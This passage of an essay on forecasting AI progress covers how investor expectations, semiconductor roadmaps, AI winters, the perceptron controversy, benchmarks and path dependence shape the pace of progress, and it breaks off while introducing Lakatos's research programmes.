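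Results from other fields are mixed. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found nearly the reverse, with models matching human researchers in broad direction but falling far behind in concrete approaches. However, it scores proposals by how closely they resemble what researchers went on to publish, so a good idea that nobody pursued counts as a miss.

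For now, AI adds attempts and some judgment on problems that have a score, while people choose the problems. frmsaul (2026) points out in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that somebody still has to decide which numbers are worth raising. If these decisions take up half of researchers' time and AI makes the rest of their work ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as fast, compared with 5.3 times if the decisions take up a tenth. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early evidence that AI cannot yet do this.

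### Money, equipment and institutions

Psychologists mostly study people who already have a problem, the tools to work on it and time to spare. Their theories leave out who pays for these. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, AI agents did 800 hours of research for about $18,000, so a company could easily afford ten times as much. Experiments on the largest models are different. If each costs the same amount of computing and the supply grows 2.5× a year, running ten times as many takes two and a half years. If researchers need ever larger experiments to learn anything new, the number may not grow at all. (Ideas may also get harder to find as a field matures.)

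Better judgment would then be the main way to speed up. When Jaffe and Sherburn entered their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, the model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes judgment improves as fast on the largest experiments as on problems that fit on one chip.

Institutions also affect how many attempts are repeats. When Chen and colleagues stopped their five agents from reading each other's results on flattery, the share of the gap the agents closed fell from 23 to 17 percent. Each condition was a single run, so the size of the effect is uncertain. AI companies keep many of their results secret, so they probably spend part of their computing on experiments that rivals have already done.

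## Moore's law and the study of expectations: forecasts that help to make themselves true

Companies order chips and build data centers years before they know what the resulting AI systems will be able to do. Their spending therefore depends on how much progress they expect, and it also affects how much progress follows. Scholars in STS have studied this loop in other technologies, and argue that a forecast can help cause what it predicts. Their standard example is Moore's law.

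In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a founder of Intel, used five data points to predict that the number of components on the most economical chip would double every year until 1975. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to about two years. The number kept growing at a fairly regular pace for decades, and economists came to treat the trend almost as a law of nature.

### MacKenzie's argument

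Some economists called such patterns "natural trajectories". In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie objected to comparing them to the path of a thrown stone. He argued that a technological trend never has momentum of its own, and that it lasts partly because engineers and investors believe it will and plan accordingly.

His main evidence came from supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the industry broadly agreed that speeds would rise tenfold every five years. The designer of the ETA10 told MacKenzie that he had simply decided it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert told the designer to expect components about four times as fast, so he got the remaining factor of 2.5 by running several processors at once.

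The same expectation also held designers back. A more ambitious machine was more likely to fail and cost more to build, and few supercomputers sold for over $20 million. Managers used the usual rate of progress to judge which goals were realistic. Designers therefore had reasons to avoid going much faster as well as much slower, which helps explain why progress was so regular.

People may follow a trend they dislike. Some managers mechanized their factories because they assumed that competitors would. Some critics of ever more accurate nuclear missiles thought nobody could stop the trend, so they didn't oppose it, and the lack of opposition made it easier for the trend to continue. An AI company is in a similar position if it would prefer to slow down but expects its rivals to carry on.

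### How the prediction became a schedule

MacKenzie complained that hardly anyone had studied what caused Moore's law. Mollick (2006) later studied this in *Establishing Moore's Law* and found that belief in the law can't explain its early years. Moore told Mollick he didn't think anybody had planned their business around the 1975 version.

That changed when memory chips became a standard product and Japanese firms began to make them. Around 1980, American manufacturers tried out new techniques on one generation of memory chips to prepare for the next, and ran into delays. Earlier, such delays would have postponed the whole generation, because nobody else could have supplied the market. This time Japanese firms upgraded their existing designs, reached the market almost two years earlier and took most of it. A firm could now lose by attempting too much as well as too little. In Mollick's account,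 competition forced firms to keep up, and they used the trend to judge how fast to move.

Some of the law's accuracy also comes from changes in its definition. Mollick could find nobody who knew the source of the popular version, a doubling every 18 months, and in his data on memory chips the doubling took 26 months. Moore's 1975 chart, which his partner Robert Noyce reprinted in popular articles, looks smooth partly because it has no chips from 1965 to 1968, when products fell short of the trend. A forecaster who cites a long record of success should check that people measured the same thing throughout.

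Moore may have acted more deliberately than Mollick suggests. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), he designed the law as a tool for driving innovation and selling chips. Intel could keep pace with the law only if other companies developed the necessary materials and equipment, so he and his closest associates promoted it throughout the industry. According to Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, Moore grew comfortable with the term "Moore's law" only once the law "almost drove" the industry instead of just recording its progress.

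### The roadmaps

A new generation of chips needs new equipment for printing circuits, new materials and new packaging, usually from different companies. A supplier that finishes years before the others has nobody to sell to. The American industry dealt with this by publishing shared plans, which Spencer and Seidel describe from the inside in *International Technology Roadmaps*.

In November 1992 about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Texas to plan the next 15 years of chip technology. They started from a table in which the smallest features on a chip shrank from 0.5 micrometers in 1992 to 0.1 in 2007. Eleven groups then worked out what their technologies would have to do to meet those dates. The plan also allotted 35 percent of the target cost of processing silicon to lithography, the printing of circuits.

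The 1994 edition assumed that chips would keep quadrupling in complexity every three years until about 2010. Many experts doubted this, but the planners could not agree on how fast progress would slow, so they planned for no slowdown.

The economist Kenneth Flamm's *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (2004) describes the law up to the 1980s as a "self-reinforcing expectations mechanism". Firms kept to the schedule because they expected their competitors to, even if a different pace would have been more profitable for everyone. In the 1990s the industry tried to speed up. New manufacturing generations, each of which halves the area of a component, began to arrive every two years instead of every three. By Flamm's basic calculation, this raised the yearly fall in component cost from 21 to 29 percent.

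Flamm thinks it may be impossible to tell how much of the speedup came from the roadmaps, because Korean and Taiwanese competitors were growing stronger at the same time.

### Promises and requirements

The roadmaps are an unusually formal case of something that happens in many fields. In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) argued that promises about a technology turn into requirements. Researchers say that a new method could do something valuable, which attracts money. Funders and partners then want to know what will be ready and when, so the researchers have to deliver what they had described only as possible. Van Lente developed the idea further with Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science policy.

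*A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) proposed studying how people use forecasts, whether or not the forecasts are correct. Forecasts help to raise money and coordinate work, especially before there is a product to test. When they fail, they can damage the reputation of a whole profession or industry. How much people expect also varies with how closely they are involved in the research. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced a journal issue on this kind of work.

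Brown and Michael also warn that after a technology succeeds, people tend to credit its technical merits and forget how uncertain its future once looked. People also revise their memory of what they expected to fit what happened. Histories of successful trends are therefore likely to make them look more inevitable than they were.

### A model with expectations in it

The simple model treats the growth rate as given. To include expectations, suppose that

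**g = a + b × e**

where g is actual growth, e is the growth that investors expect, a is the growth that would happen even if they expected none, and b is how strongly growth responds to expectations. If investors expect exactly what happens, e equals g, and the equation becomes

**g = a / (1 − b)**

Suppose growth is measured in doublings of effective compute a year. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, growth is 2 doublings, or 4× a year. Investors expect 2 doublings, and their spending adds the second, so their forecast comes true. If they come to respond half as strongly to their forecasts, b falls to 0.25 and growth falls to 1.33 doublings, or about 2.5× a year, although the technology hasn't changed.

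The next table compares three fields that have all doubled twice a year. The last column shows how long it would take to close a gap of 1,000,000 at the lower rate.

| b | a | Growth so far | Growth if investors respond half as strongly | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.67 | 30 |

The three fields have identical histories, so extrapolating the trend gives the same forecast for each. A long, steady trend is therefore weaker evidence about the future than it seems, because it may depend on confidence that has not yet changed.

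A loss of confidence can lower growth temporarily or permanently. Suppose investors always expect next year's growth to equal last year's. If a scare cuts their expectation from 2 to 1 for a single year but b stays at 0.5, growth falls to 1.5, then recovers to 1.75 and 1.88 on its way back to 2. If b itself falls to 0.25 instead, growth also drops to 1.5 in the first year, but then it falls to 1.38 and settles at 1.33.

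Expectations also amplify technical setbacks. If b is 0.5 and a falls by 0.2, growth eventually falls by 0.4, because investors respond to the slowdown by spending less. If b reached 1, no steady rate would satisfy the equation. Growth and expectations would push each other up until money or some physical resource ran out, much as in a bubble.

### AI winters and the Lighthill report

AI researchers call periods when funders lost faith in their field "AI winters". Historians usually count two, one in the mid-1970s and one in the early 1990s.

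The best-known episode of the first AI winter began when Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside AI, to review the field. In his 1973 report, he found some value in programs for practical automation and in computer models of the brain, but little in the work on general-purpose robots that was supposed to connect them. He judged that researchers had promised far more than they had delivered, and he blamed the "combinatorial explosion". Methods that worked on toy problems failed on realistic ones because the number of possibilities grew too fast, as it does in Newell and Simon's search spaces.

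British funding for AI then shrank, and research continued at only a few universities. Funding grew again in 1983 with the Alvey program, which devoted £350 million to advanced computing, including AI. Japan had announced an ambitious "Fifth Generation" computer project, and the British government didn't want to fall behind, although nobody had overcome the combinatorial explosion in the meantime. As with memory chips, people changed how much they spent because of what they expected a rival to do.

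The episode shows that expectations affect funding, but it is weaker evidence that funding determined the pace of progress. Lighthill's technical criticism was largely right, so British AI might have advanced slowly even with a generous budget. Moravec's account of researchers stuck with 1-MIPS machines until about 1990 suggests that money mattered too. In the model, a was low and b fell. We can't tell from one country's history how much each contributed.

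Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the "AI winter" metaphor is misleading because AI is a bundle of technologies, many of which kept improving while the field as a whole was out of favor. The metaphor also implies that winters return like seasons, whereas funding depended on academic rivalries, politics and international competition. Galanos adds that hype often moves from one social group to another instead of fading. Two past winters are therefore not enough reason to predict a third.

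Galanos also interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly about promises and funding. They worried that hype might harm their research by making people expect too much, yet many admitted they often had to exaggerate slightly to win over investors. This is a familiar trap, because a bold promise brings money to the researcher who makes it, but the whole field suffers if funders stop believing such promises.

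### The boom of 2026

*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) reports that private investment in AI was about $93.5 billion in 2022, 18 times as much as in 2013. That is growth of about 38 percent a year. Thais argues that plentiful money combined with short deadlines rewards researchers who exaggerate how fast they are progressing.

The sums have since become far larger. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its revenue that quarter was $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, so they make sense only if the company expects to grow much more.

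Much of the industry's money is borrowed. Reuters (2026) reports in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes it easier for trouble in one place to spread. It also said share prices looked stretched on some measures and depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

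Unlike the researchers Lighthill reviewed, AI companies in 2026 have customers. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, and spending funded by revenue depends on what a company's systems can already do, not only on investors' hopes. But revenue can also fall short of expectations. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*.

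Epoch AI's figures can be used to estimate roughly how much a loss of confidence could slow AI progress. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 76 percent of the growth in training compute. If all the growth in spending depends on expectations, b is 0.76. If investors then responded half as strongly to expectations, growth in training compute would fall from 5.2× to 1.9× a year. With algorithmic progress at 10× a year, closing a 1,000,000-fold gap would take 4.7 years instead of 3.5. The delay would be longer if algorithmic progress also slowed.

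Compute could keep growing for a while after confidence fell. Hype can spread within months, as Brooks observes, but companies sign contracts for data centers years ahead, and data centers already built would keep running after a crash. A forecaster who watched only the compute trend would therefore notice the loss of confidence late. Bond sales and new orders for chips could give an earlier warning.

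### Can belief move physics?

MacKenzie accepts that expecting transistors to shrink isn't enough to make them shrink. He notes that many widely held predictions about technology turn out false, and that the material world helps determine which trends can last. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* compares Moore's law to the laws of economics, which depend on both scarcity and announcements by institutions such as central banks.

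Moore's own industry shows that expecting a technology to succeed isn't always enough to make it succeed. In 1975 Moore expected a new kind of memory chip, based on charge-coupled devices, to keep the yearly doubling going for a few more years. The industry also expected the devices to succeed, but they turned out to be sensitive to natural background radiation and failed as memory, so the pace slowed almost immediately.

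Expectations about hydrogen cars changed what companies did without producing the hoped-for result. Bakker and Budde, in *Technological hype and disappointment*, describe how hype can end a "waiting game", in which everyone holds back until others move. Carmakers have little reason to sell hydrogen cars before there are filling stations, and nobody wants to build the stations before there are cars. High expectations set off a race to innovate, but disappointment followed. Brown and Michael's main case, transplanting animal organs into people, also faced obstacles, in this case biological ones. Animals are different enough from people that patients' immune systems may reject the organs, but similar enough that animal diseases may spread to patients.

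We can add such limits to the model with a ceiling L, so that growth is the smaller of a + b × e and L. Suppose that a is 1, b is 0.5 and investors expect growth of 2, but the technology allows only 1.5. Growth is then 1.5, and extra money makes no difference. Expectations matter only when progress is below the ceiling, where more money or better coordination would speed it up. The ETA10's designer was in that position because he could use more chips, even though he couldn't make them improve tenfold.

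### How one might measure b

We can split b into two parts: how much more people spend when they expect faster progress, and how much faster progress becomes when they spend more. If expecting one extra doubling a year adds 0.8 doublings to yearly spending growth, and each extra doubling of spending adds 0.6 doublings to progress, then b is 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.5. Researchers could estimate the first part by regularly asking companies for their forecasts and budgets.

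Simply comparing past expectations with later growth would overstate b, because experts often expect fast progress for good reasons. Moore's forecasts were accurate partly because he had seen upcoming chips. The last data point in his 1965 paper was a product that Fairchild had not yet released, and he told Mollick that he generally knew what was coming a year or two before most people.

A better test would use a change in expectations that had nothing to do with the technology, and the roadmaps come close to providing one. The 1999 edition called for a return to three years between manufacturing generations, after the industry had moved to two. That lowered the official expectation from 0.5 to 0.33 doublings of density a year. If b had been 0.5, growth should have fallen to about 0.42 doublings a year, and the next generation should have taken 2.4 years. Flamm reports that it arrived in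 2001, after only two years. The previous speedup is also hard to explain as the industry simply following the roadmap, since one generation arrived a year earlier than planned in the 1994 edition.

These cases suggest that the published documents had less influence than their reputation implies. They don't show that b was zero, because firms may have ignored the official date and expected their rivals to stay on the faster schedule. Also, much of the equipment for 2001 was probably in development by 1999. A sudden rise in interest rates would be a cleaner test for AI, because it would make borrowing harder without changing what the technology can do. If companies that depend on loans then fell behind those with large profits, the difference would help show how much progress depends on investors' confidence.

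## The neural network controversy and the rise of benchmarks

Expectations affect which methods a field develops, as well as how much money it gets. Neural networks underlie almost every leading AI system in 2026, yet most AI researchers had given up on them by 1970, and many lost interest again around 2000. This history is an example of path dependence, in which early choices affect what is possible later. If path dependence is strong, today's dominant method may owe its lead partly to luck, and forecasters should be less sure that it is the best way to make further progress.

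The best-studied episode is the dispute over the perceptron, an early neural network. *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that researchers drew a much broader conclusion than a few mathematical proofs supported. Olazaran's doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), gives the details.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

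In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify simple images. A grid of light sensors fed a layer of detectors, each wired to some of the sensors. An output unit multiplied each detector's signal by an adjustable weight, added the results, and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. Rosenblatt showed that the machine would learn any classification that some setting of its weights could produce.

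Some classifications have no such setting. The simplest is "exclusive or", where the output should fire if exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. The output must fire for either input alone, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so t can't be negative. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the output also fires when both inputs are on.

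An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It switches on only when both inputs are on, and cancels their signals. Researchers knew this by 1961, but they had no reliable way to train a network with more than one layer of adjustable weights.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved similar results for larger problems. A perceptron with one adjustable layer can tell whether the number of lit sensors is odd or even only if at least one of its detectors is wired to all the sensors. To tell whether the lit sensors on a 100 by 100 grid form a single connected shape, it needs detectors that are each wired to many hundreds of sensors. These results mattered because the perceptron's appeal was that it combined many small, local pieces of evidence. Ordinary computer programs could solve both problems easily.

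The proofs didn't cover networks with several adjustable layers. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called testing that judgement an important research problem.

### How the question was closed

David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. Since Rosenblatt wanted to model human perception, Block thought these failures hardly counted against the perceptron. He also wrote that networks with more layers were still mostly unexplored.

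By then few people were left to explore them. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had tried to train such networks, failed, and moved on in the mid-1960s to antennas and telephone lines, where its learning rule worked very well. A group at Stanford Research Institute had switched to symbolic AI, which programs computers to manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Rosenblatt continued, but his main funder, the Office of Naval Research, could offer only $40,000 or $50,000. The military research agency ARPA, later renamed DARPA, could give symbolic AI laboratories millions. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

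Olazaran argues that one side's technical superiority is a result of such a dispute, and so can't explain how it ended. But his own evidence suggests that technical problems help explain how this one ended. Two of the three main neural network groups left the field before *Perceptrons* appeared, largely because they couldn't train deeper networks, a problem that better arguments would not have solved. Still, he is right that an unsolved problem is different from an impossible one, and that symbolic AI's success and funding made the pessimistic reading much easier to believe.

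People also exaggerated the story as they retold it. Triple Ampersand (2020) reports a common belief that the book stopped AI research for a decade and a half, although symbolic AI laboratories were well funded for much of that time. In Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, Papert remarks that the standard history, in which he has a role, is a "romantic story" that resembles a fairy tale.

The closed debate may have delayed the field by about a decade. In the 1970s, Paul Werbos developed an algorithm similar to backpropagation, which trains a network by passing its errors backward through the layers, but he met resistance to using it for neural networks. Backpropagation became widely known only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in 1986. Neural networks then took another 26 years to win the field's best-known image-recognition contest. If Moravec is right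 that AI researchers were stuck with 1-MIPS machines until about 1990, an earlier start would probably have brought that victory forward by much less than a decade.

### Benchmarks as an institution

The perceptron dispute was hard to settle partly because the two sides had not agreed on a test. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) describe how the field acquired one. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, and analyzed about 90,000 papers published from 1993 to 2018. They divide the history of AI into three eras.

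| Era | How researchers judged progress | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 to mid-1980s | Arguments, small demonstrations and reputation | Rival schools of symbolic AI |
| 1987 to 2011 | Benchmarks, along with theory and peer review | Many kinds of statistical learning |
| 2012 to 2021 | Mostly benchmarks | Ever larger neural networks |

In the first era, ARPA gave a few leading scientists large grants with few conditions. In the 1980s many of its program managers lacked the expertise to assess the work, so they relied partly on how confident or nervous a speaker seemed.

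In 1985 Allen Sears, a program manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest. Teams would transcribe recordings they had never heard, the most accurate would win the grant, and all would have to share their methods. DARPA held the first contest in 1987. A statistical model narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules, and it won decisively the next year against a larger field. Linguists had earlier dismissed this kind of model as "dumb engineering", and years of argument had not settled which approach worked better. The contests settled it, even though the score was crude and ignored how important each word was to the sentence.

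Other branches of AI adopted the practice, and major conferences came to expect papers on new methods to report a record score. Funders could see what their money had bought, and newcomers could tell which ideas were worth copying. Koch and Peterson think AI advanced fastest after its researchers let outsiders choose their problems, which challenges the common belief that science needs free exploration. But benchmarks don't work everywhere. In a contest sociologists held in 2017 to predict how children's lives would turn out, machine learning could not overcome the sparse data.

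Research concentrated on deep learning later, after the neural network AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest for labeling pictures, with an error rate more than 10 percentage points below its nearest rival's. From 2013 the number of papers on deep learning grew rapidly, while the number on other methods stayed flat. The safest way to get published was to slightly improve the current record holder. Companies had similar reasons to favor deep learning. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation guarantees some improvement, whereas nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough.

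Benchmarks alone can't explain why the field converged on one approach, because for 25 years they coexisted with half a dozen competing methods. They drew the field toward one approach only when it began to improve steadily with more data and computing power, and when companies such as Google and Facebook had plenty of both. How concentrated the field appears also depends on how methods are grouped. "Deep learning" covers many designs, so a count that separated them would show more variety.

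### The hardware lottery

AlexNet had nearly the same design as LeNet, a network from 1989. The main change was training on graphics chips, which allowed 60 million parameters instead of 10,000. Engineers had developed those chips for video games and film effects, and neural networks happened to need the same kind of parallel arithmetic.

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Good ideas that don't suit them can look like failures for decades. On the blog of SIGARCH, a society for computer architects, two Google DeepMind researchers compare AlexNet, which used two graphics chips, with another 2012 neural network project that used tens of thousands of ordinary processor cores. A researcher without graphics chips could reasonably have concluded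 that large neural networks were impractical.

Hooker warns that specialized chips make it increasingly expensive to try other methods. If designers build chips for the methods that are popular now, those methods run faster and become even more popular. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests, for example, that chips optimized for transformers could lead developers to neglect text diffusion, another way of generating text, even if it would work better in the long run.

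### The Pólya urn

A simple model named after the mathematician George Pólya illustrates how far such feedback can go. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. You repeatedly draw a ball at random, put it back, and add another of the same color. Each ball could stand for a paper and its color for one of two methods, with each new author copying the method of a randomly chosen paper.

After two draws, the chance that both were red is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both were blue is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. In general, any particular sequence of n draws with r reds has the probability

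**r! × (n − r)! / (n + 1)!**

and there are n! / (r! × (n − r)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 1), whatever r is. Every possible number of red draws is therefore equally likely, and in the long run red's share can settle anywhere from 0 to 1. In a fifth of all runs, one color ends up with more than 90 percent of the balls.

Someone who saw only the end of such a run would probably look for the reason red was better, but there isn't one. Each new ball changes the share less as the urn fills up, so the share looks stable and depends mostly on the first few draws. Historians are similarly tempted to explain why a winning technology had to win.

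*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes similar feedback in AI, in which a method that gains recognition attracts more follow-up research and tuning, which improve its results. The results then seem to justify the recognition.

### "They were revived because they worked"

Neural networks very likely came back because they worked better than the other methods. In the urn model, shares hardly move once the urn holds many balls, so if popularity had been all that mattered, the established methods would have kept their lead after 2012. Instead, neural networks overtook them within a few years.

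We can represent merit in the urn model by making each red ball twice as likely to be drawn as each blue one. Red then roughly quadruples each time blue doubles. If the urn starts with 10 red balls and 1,000 blue, red catches up when there are about 100,000 of each, a 198-fold increase in the total. If the total number of papers grows 20 percent a year, that takes 29 years. In this version, the better method overcomes its early disadvantage, but only after decades.

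The outcome is less reassuring if researchers follow the crowd more strongly. Suppose the chance of drawing a color is proportional to the square of the number of balls of that color. One color then eventually receives every new ball, and it may be the worse one. A forecaster who thinks a good idea always wins eventually is assuming that this feedback is weak, or that outsiders with their own money can ignore it.

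A method's merit can also change as computers improve. LeNet's successors were a poor choice on the computers of 1995 and an excellent one on those of 2012. The performance of neural networks is therefore a good explanation of their revival, but it doesn't show that they would have won with any other kind of chip, or that transformers would beat every rival that received equal investment.

### Progress at what, exactly?

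David Chapman, who worked in AI in the 1980s, argues in *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* (Meaningness) that the field has always borrowed its standards from six others: science, engineering, mathematics, philosophy, design and spectacle. These standards conflict, so researchers disagree about which results count as progress.

The perceptron, for example, fared differently by different standards. Minsky and Papert's proofs were a serious blow to it as mathematics, while Widrow's learning rule was an engineering success in telephone equipment. As a scientific model of human perception, the perceptron might even gain from failing where people fail. It had also done very well as spectacle, since the press had speculated that it might replace human brains.

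A benchmark avoids such disputes by choosing one standard. Chapman complains that a typical paper reports what percentage of a task some design got right, without explaining why. He counts such a result as scientific progress only if researchers find out where the improvement comes from, which requires testing many variants of the program and the task. Koch and Peterson give the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which effectively solved the prediction task but left biologists no closer to understanding how proteins fold.

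The choice of standard also affects which methods researchers develop. Early papers on machine learning often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which made programs that learned from little data look better. Later papers mostly replaced these plots with tables of accuracy alone. AI is still weak at learning from little experience, perhaps partly because few researchers were competing to improve it.

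In the simple model, one growth rate may therefore not apply to every ability. Suppose progress on tasks with popular benchmarks is equivalent to tenfold growth in effective compute a year, and progress on neglected tasks to threefold growth. A millionfold gap then takes 6 years to close for the first group and 12.6 for the second. A forecaster who measured only the benchmarks would predict success on the neglected tasks more than six years too early. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in mathematics and programming, which is consistent with such a difference.

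### Is research too concentrated?

Concentration has benefits. The SIGARCH post points out that gains compound when everyone improves the same kind of platform, and that ideas compete on more equal terms. It also warns that one fundamental limit could then stall the whole field.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the gap is six orders of magnitude and the field covers one a year if everybody works on the main approach. Suppose also that developing a replacement would take a fifth of the field's effort for five years.

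| Strategy | Main approach never stalls | Main approach stalls after four orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works on the main approach until it stalls | 6 years | 11 years |
| A fifth of effort goes to a replacement for the first five years | 7 years | 7 years |

In this example, pursuing several approaches adds one year if the main approach keeps working and saves four years if it stalls, so it saves time on average when the chance of a stall is above 20 percent. This holds only if researchers can identify a suitable replacement in advance, which seems difficult given the history of neural networks.

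The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. In *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) warn that the loss of variety in AI research may be a sign that the field is repeating the mistake it made when it neglected neural networks. They argue by analogy and don't identify a neglected method that would do better. Meanwhile, progress has sped up. Developers found large gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning without abandoning neural networks, so the main approach has not yet stalled, though its progress doesn't show how well the alternatives would have done.

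AI researchers could make concentrating on one approach less harmful by developing replacements faster. If a replacement took one year instead of five, a field that had neglected alternatives would lose only about ten months when its main approach stalled. But so far, AI agents have mostly explored familiar ideas, both in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests and in Chen and colleagues' work on flattery.

Automated research may also have its own version of the urn. AI agents usually continue with whichever idea scored best, but the score depends partly on how they happened to program it. In one typical case in *The Implementation Lottery* (2026), twelve programs that implemented the same idea scored from 86.25 to 87.5 percent on 160 test questions. That difference of two questions could be enough to make an agent drop one idea and spend the rest of its budget on another. Testing several programs for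 each idea would reduce the role of luck, but the agent could then test fewer ideas.

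## Kuhn, Lakatos and Popper: when a trend should be expected to break

Whether a field should concentrate on one approach depends largely on how long that approach will keep working. Since the 1960s, philosophers of science have argued about the similar question of when scientists should stick with an approach that has run into trouble. Thomas Kuhn, Imre Lakatos and Karl Popper gave different answers, and each answer matters to anyone extrapolating a trend.

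### Kuhn's puzzles and crises

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) argued that astronomers and physicists share paradigms, which is why they disagree much less about fundamentals than psychologists and sociologists do. A paradigm is an achievement, such as Newton's *Principia*, that a whole field uses for a time as a model of good problems and solutions.

While a paradigm lasts, scientists do what Kuhn called normal science. They work on puzzles that resemble ones they have already solved, using methods they trust, so solutions accumulate steadily. They ignore results that don't fit, or explain them away. They start to lose confidence in the paradigm when these anomalies pile up, or when one casts doubt on equipment that everybody uses. Kuhn called a widespread loss of confidence a crisis. It ends in a revolution if researchers find a better paradigm.

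According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a replacement paradigm has to solve most of the anomalies that caused the crisis and keep nearly all of the old paradigm's power to solve quantitative problems. It still loses some of the old paradigm's explanations, which philosophers call "Kuhn-loss". AI had a loss of this kind when neural networks displaced expert systems, which applied hand-written rules and could list the rules behind each answer.

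Kuhn's account implies long stretches of steady growth separated by breaks. A forecaster can extrapolate within a stretch but not across a break. Researchers' confidence is a poor guide to how close the next break is, because their training keeps them strongly committed to the paradigm until a crisis is under way.

### The chance of a paradigm change

Suppose the chance of a paradigm change is p each year. The chance of at least one in n years is then

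**1 − (1 − p)^n**

At 5 percent a year, this gives 40 percent over ten years and 64 percent over twenty.

History gives only a rough estimate of p. Koch and Peterson's three eras of AI imply two changes in the 70 years since 1956, or 2.9 percent a year, which is 25 percent over a decade. We can also use only the deep learning era, which has not been replaced in the 14 years since 2012. Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then gives 1/16, or about 6 percent a year and 48 percent over a decade. Five percent is therefore a reasonable guess, but two events are so few that they are compatible with anything from about 0.5 to 9 percent.

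A constant yearly chance of a revolution also fits Kuhn's theory badly, because he expected revolutions to follow crises. If the yearly chance is 2 percent in normal times and 20 percent in a crisis, the chance over a decade is 18 percent in normal times and 89 percent in a crisis. For a forecast, deciding whether the field is in a crisis therefore matters more than refining the average yearly chance.

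A forecaster can combine "trend continues" with "trend replaced" by giving each a probability. If the gap is a factor of 1,000,000 and growth is one order of magnitude a year, the milestone is six years away on the current trend. A 5 percent yearly chance of a change means a 26 percent chance of one within those six years. For simplicity, this example assumes that any change comes after three years and is equally likely to double growth or halve it.

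| Case | Probability | Years to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 74% | 6 |
| Change, and growth doubles | 13% | 4.5 |
| Change, and growth halves | 13% | 9 |

The average is 6.2 years, hardly different from the simple extrapolation, but the range is much wider.

The even split between faster and slower is probably wrong, though. If the old approach still works, researchers have little reason to leave it for a worse one, so a replacement should usually speed progress up. If the old approach has stalled, they may adopt a replacement before it is ready, and progress could be slow for years while they work out how to use it. It is therefore better to estimate the chance of a stall separately from the chance of a discovery.

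Paradigm changes matter most in long forecasts. If deep learning needed 30 years to reach human-level AI, and each year there was a 5 percent chance that another paradigm would replace it, the chance of it being replaced first would be 79 percent. Yudkowsky made this argument against Cotra's forecast without giving a number.

AI could also affect how often paradigms change. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, calls its capacity for paradigm-shifting discovery unproven. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply. In Kuhn's terms, that is still puzzle-solving, though brilliant. But even an AI that only solved puzzles could bring the next break sooner. A paradigm with six orders of magnitude of progress left would last six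 years if progress ran at one order of magnitude a year, but two years if it ran at three.

### Lakatos's research programmes

Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, thought Kuhn had made scientific change look like a religious conversion. He wanted a rational test of when an approach was in trouble. Counting failures could not be that test, because every theory conflicts with some observations from the start.

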